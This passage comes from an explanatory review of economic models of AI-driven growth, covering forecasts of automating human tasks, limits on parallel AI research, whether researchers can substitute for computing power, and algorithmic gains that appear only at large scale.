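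He argues that about a decade ago AI changed from systems built for one task to systems that can apply what they learn to many. The data behind the simulations end between 2017 and 2023, so they would hardly show the effects of this change. He notes that the length of tasks AI can complete has grown rapidly, and he expects physical work to follow the same pattern once general-purpose robots arrive.

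If people did 19% of tasks in 2023, McCluskey's forecast that they will do only 1% by 2030 requires their share to shrink by about 34% a year, compared with 1.7% a year since 1950. Even in the computer industry, the human share shrank by only about 4% a year. AI may be taking over software work that fast, but McCluskey has much weaker evidence for physical work. He cites two robotics papers as signs that better software can make up for clumsy hardware, but this is far from showing that robots can rewire a house. Jones notes that developing self-driving cars has already taken more than 20 years, counting from a well-known race in 2005.

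McCluskey expects scarce energy to limit growth once human labour is no longer the bottleneck, and the same formula would apply to energy. His further claim that σ stops mattering at that point is therefore not quite right. But an energy bottleneck would probably ease faster than a labour bottleneck, because machines can build power stations but can't add to the supply of people.

Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) responds to the January draft. Coey objects less to a particular speed of automation than to a model that fixes the speed from decades of old data. He thinks the last few years of AI progress are important new information. For example, AI could lower β by helping scientists combine earlier work, and raise λ by helping them search more efficiently. The slow scenario is so close to the threshold that a small change in either could make growth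 explosive.

Coey adds that companies would direct research at the tasks that hold them back, whereas in the model new ideas improve machines by the same percentage at every task. The incentive is large, since a 1% saving on work that takes 60% of income is worth 30 times as much as a 1% saving on software. But companies have always had that incentive, so the historical pace of automation already includes much of its effect. Coey's point adds to the forecast only if AI makes the hardest tasks easier to automate than they used to be.

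Coey also suggests including digital workers, whose number could grow as fast as companies invest in them. The machines in Jones and Tonetti's model can already multiply this way, and they completely replace workers at any task they can do. Digital workers would therefore speed up growth only if they were better than those machines at the tasks people still do.

Coey's most useful suggestion may be that workers and machines could do bottleneck tasks together. In the version where people always keep some tasks, growth falls to 0.5% a year because people's productivity hardly improves. If better AI tools made nurses and electricians 2% more productive every year, growth would settle at about 2%. Coey admits that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model with them, and neither he nor McCluskey reran the calculation.

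### How many researchers can work at once?

Research can have bottlenecks of its own even when machines do all of it. A second identical factory doubles production, but a second team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing (Trammell 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*). More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

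The exponent λ already allows for duplicated work, but it still lets progress become arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers. Philip Trammell considers this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over. He argues that there is a limit to how much research effort people can use at any given time, and that it rises only with better technology for dividing up research, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

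The ceiling in AI research has two causes. Some computations cannot start until others finish, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten each one. Researchers also have to share results and avoid repeating one another's work. AIs can copy what they know instantly, so Trammell expects the ceiling to rise sharply when they replace human researchers. The ceiling would still be finite, even if the number of AIs doing research kept growing.

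He distinguishes three cases.

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, it makes no difference and the usual results hold.
- If it rises more slowly than that but fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research, growth still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to keep growth steady, automation may raise the growth rate once but cannot make it keep rising.

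The growth equation for AI software can illustrate these cases. We assume that the number of chips is fixed, λ is 1 and r is 1.2, a typical estimate for AI research. We also assume that the ceiling limits research from the start and that the first doubling of efficiency takes eight months.

| Rise in the ceiling when efficiency rises by 1% | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time taken by the fifth doubling |
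| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% or more | 11% shorter | 5 months |
| 0.9% | 5% shorter | 7 months |
| 0.83% | The same | 8 months |
| 0.7% | 10% longer | 12 months |

The equation reaches a singularity after about six years in the first row and about 15 in the second. A ceiling that rises slightly more slowly than efficiency can therefore cause a long delay, and one that rises a little more slowly than that prevents acceleration. These small differences matter because an r of 1.2 is only just above the threshold of 1. With an r of 2, growth would accelerate as long as the ceiling rose by more than 0.5%.

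Past data do not show which row is right. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers usually limited progress in the past, so progress rarely reached the ceiling. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model faster, and measuring when extra agents stop helping. Researchers would also have to find out how many more agents could help if they were better coordinated.

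Trammell still expects automated research to produce an explosion. He notes that the ceiling limits only the benefit of having more researchers, and AI researchers could also become more intelligent. They might eventually vary more in how they think than people do, although today's copies of one model think very much alike. To illustrate the value of different ways of thinking, he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

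### Can researchers replace computing power?

If a laboratory has a fixed number of chips, better software gives it more AI researchers but no more chips to test their ideas on. Whether progress can then accelerate depends on how much clever researchers can make up for the limited number of experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ between research labour and computing power. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how the laboratories' mix of labour and computing changed as computing became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If laboratories readily replace the more expensive input with the cheaper one, σ is high.

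The elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, σ, is about 2.6 in the main version of the analysis, which means that researchers can easily replace computing power, but about zero in a second version, which means that they can't replace it at all.

The difference comes from how the two versions count experiments. The main version counts computing power itself, while the second counts experiments near the size of the best current models. Suppose a laboratory's computing power grows 100-fold and its staff tenfold, while training a state-of-the-art model comes to require 100 times as much computing power. The laboratory can run only as many full-size experiments as before, so each researcher has ten times as much computing power but a tenth as many full-size experiments. The right measure depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, and Whitfill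 and Wu's data are not enough to determine that. The sample is also small, covering four companies over about a decade.

The two results have very different consequences. One estimate for AI developers puts salaries at a third of research costs. At that share, the formula for unlimited tasks implies that unlimited AI labour would raise research output by half if σ were one half, and hardly at all if σ were close to zero. The computing limit would then prevent better software from setting off an explosion by itself, and research would speed up only as companies added chips. If σ is 2.6, a shortage of chips would slow progress somewhat but would not cap it or stop it from accelerating.

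### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Small experiments are less informative if the benefits of the best algorithms appear only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence of this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the period's main inventions on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. From other published work, they estimated that the inventions they had not tested added less than another tenfold, for a total below 100-fold.

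They then measured how the gains changed with the size of the training run. Most inventions helped by about the same factor at every size. The important exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text one step at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with computing power. Extrapolated to the largest models, the gains came to about 6,930-fold, mostly because of this switch.

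This matters for forecasts. Suppose a new algorithm is twice as efficient as the old one in small models, and its advantage doubles whenever computing power rises tenfold. After a 1,000-fold rise in computing power, it is 16 times as efficient as the old one. Anyone comparing each year's largest models would record an eightfold improvement in algorithms since the new one was introduced, even though nobody had invented another.

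Some of the measured progress in AI software may therefore come from adding chips, and that part would stop if the number of chips stopped growing. A 22,000-fold gain over 11 years is about 2.5-fold a year, while a 100-fold gain over the same period is about 1.5-fold a year. An r of 1.2 calculated from the faster rate would fall to about 0.55 at the slower one, well below the threshold of 1.

That is probably too pessimistic for laboratories that already have enormous computing power. Even with a fixed number of chips, their AI researchers could test ideas in large models and might find another invention as important as the transformer. But each test would use a large part of the available computing power, so they could run few of them. If most future gains require such tests, software would improve only about as fast as the supply of chips grew. Acceleration would then require faster growth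 in chip production, which depends on factories and power stations as well as on research.
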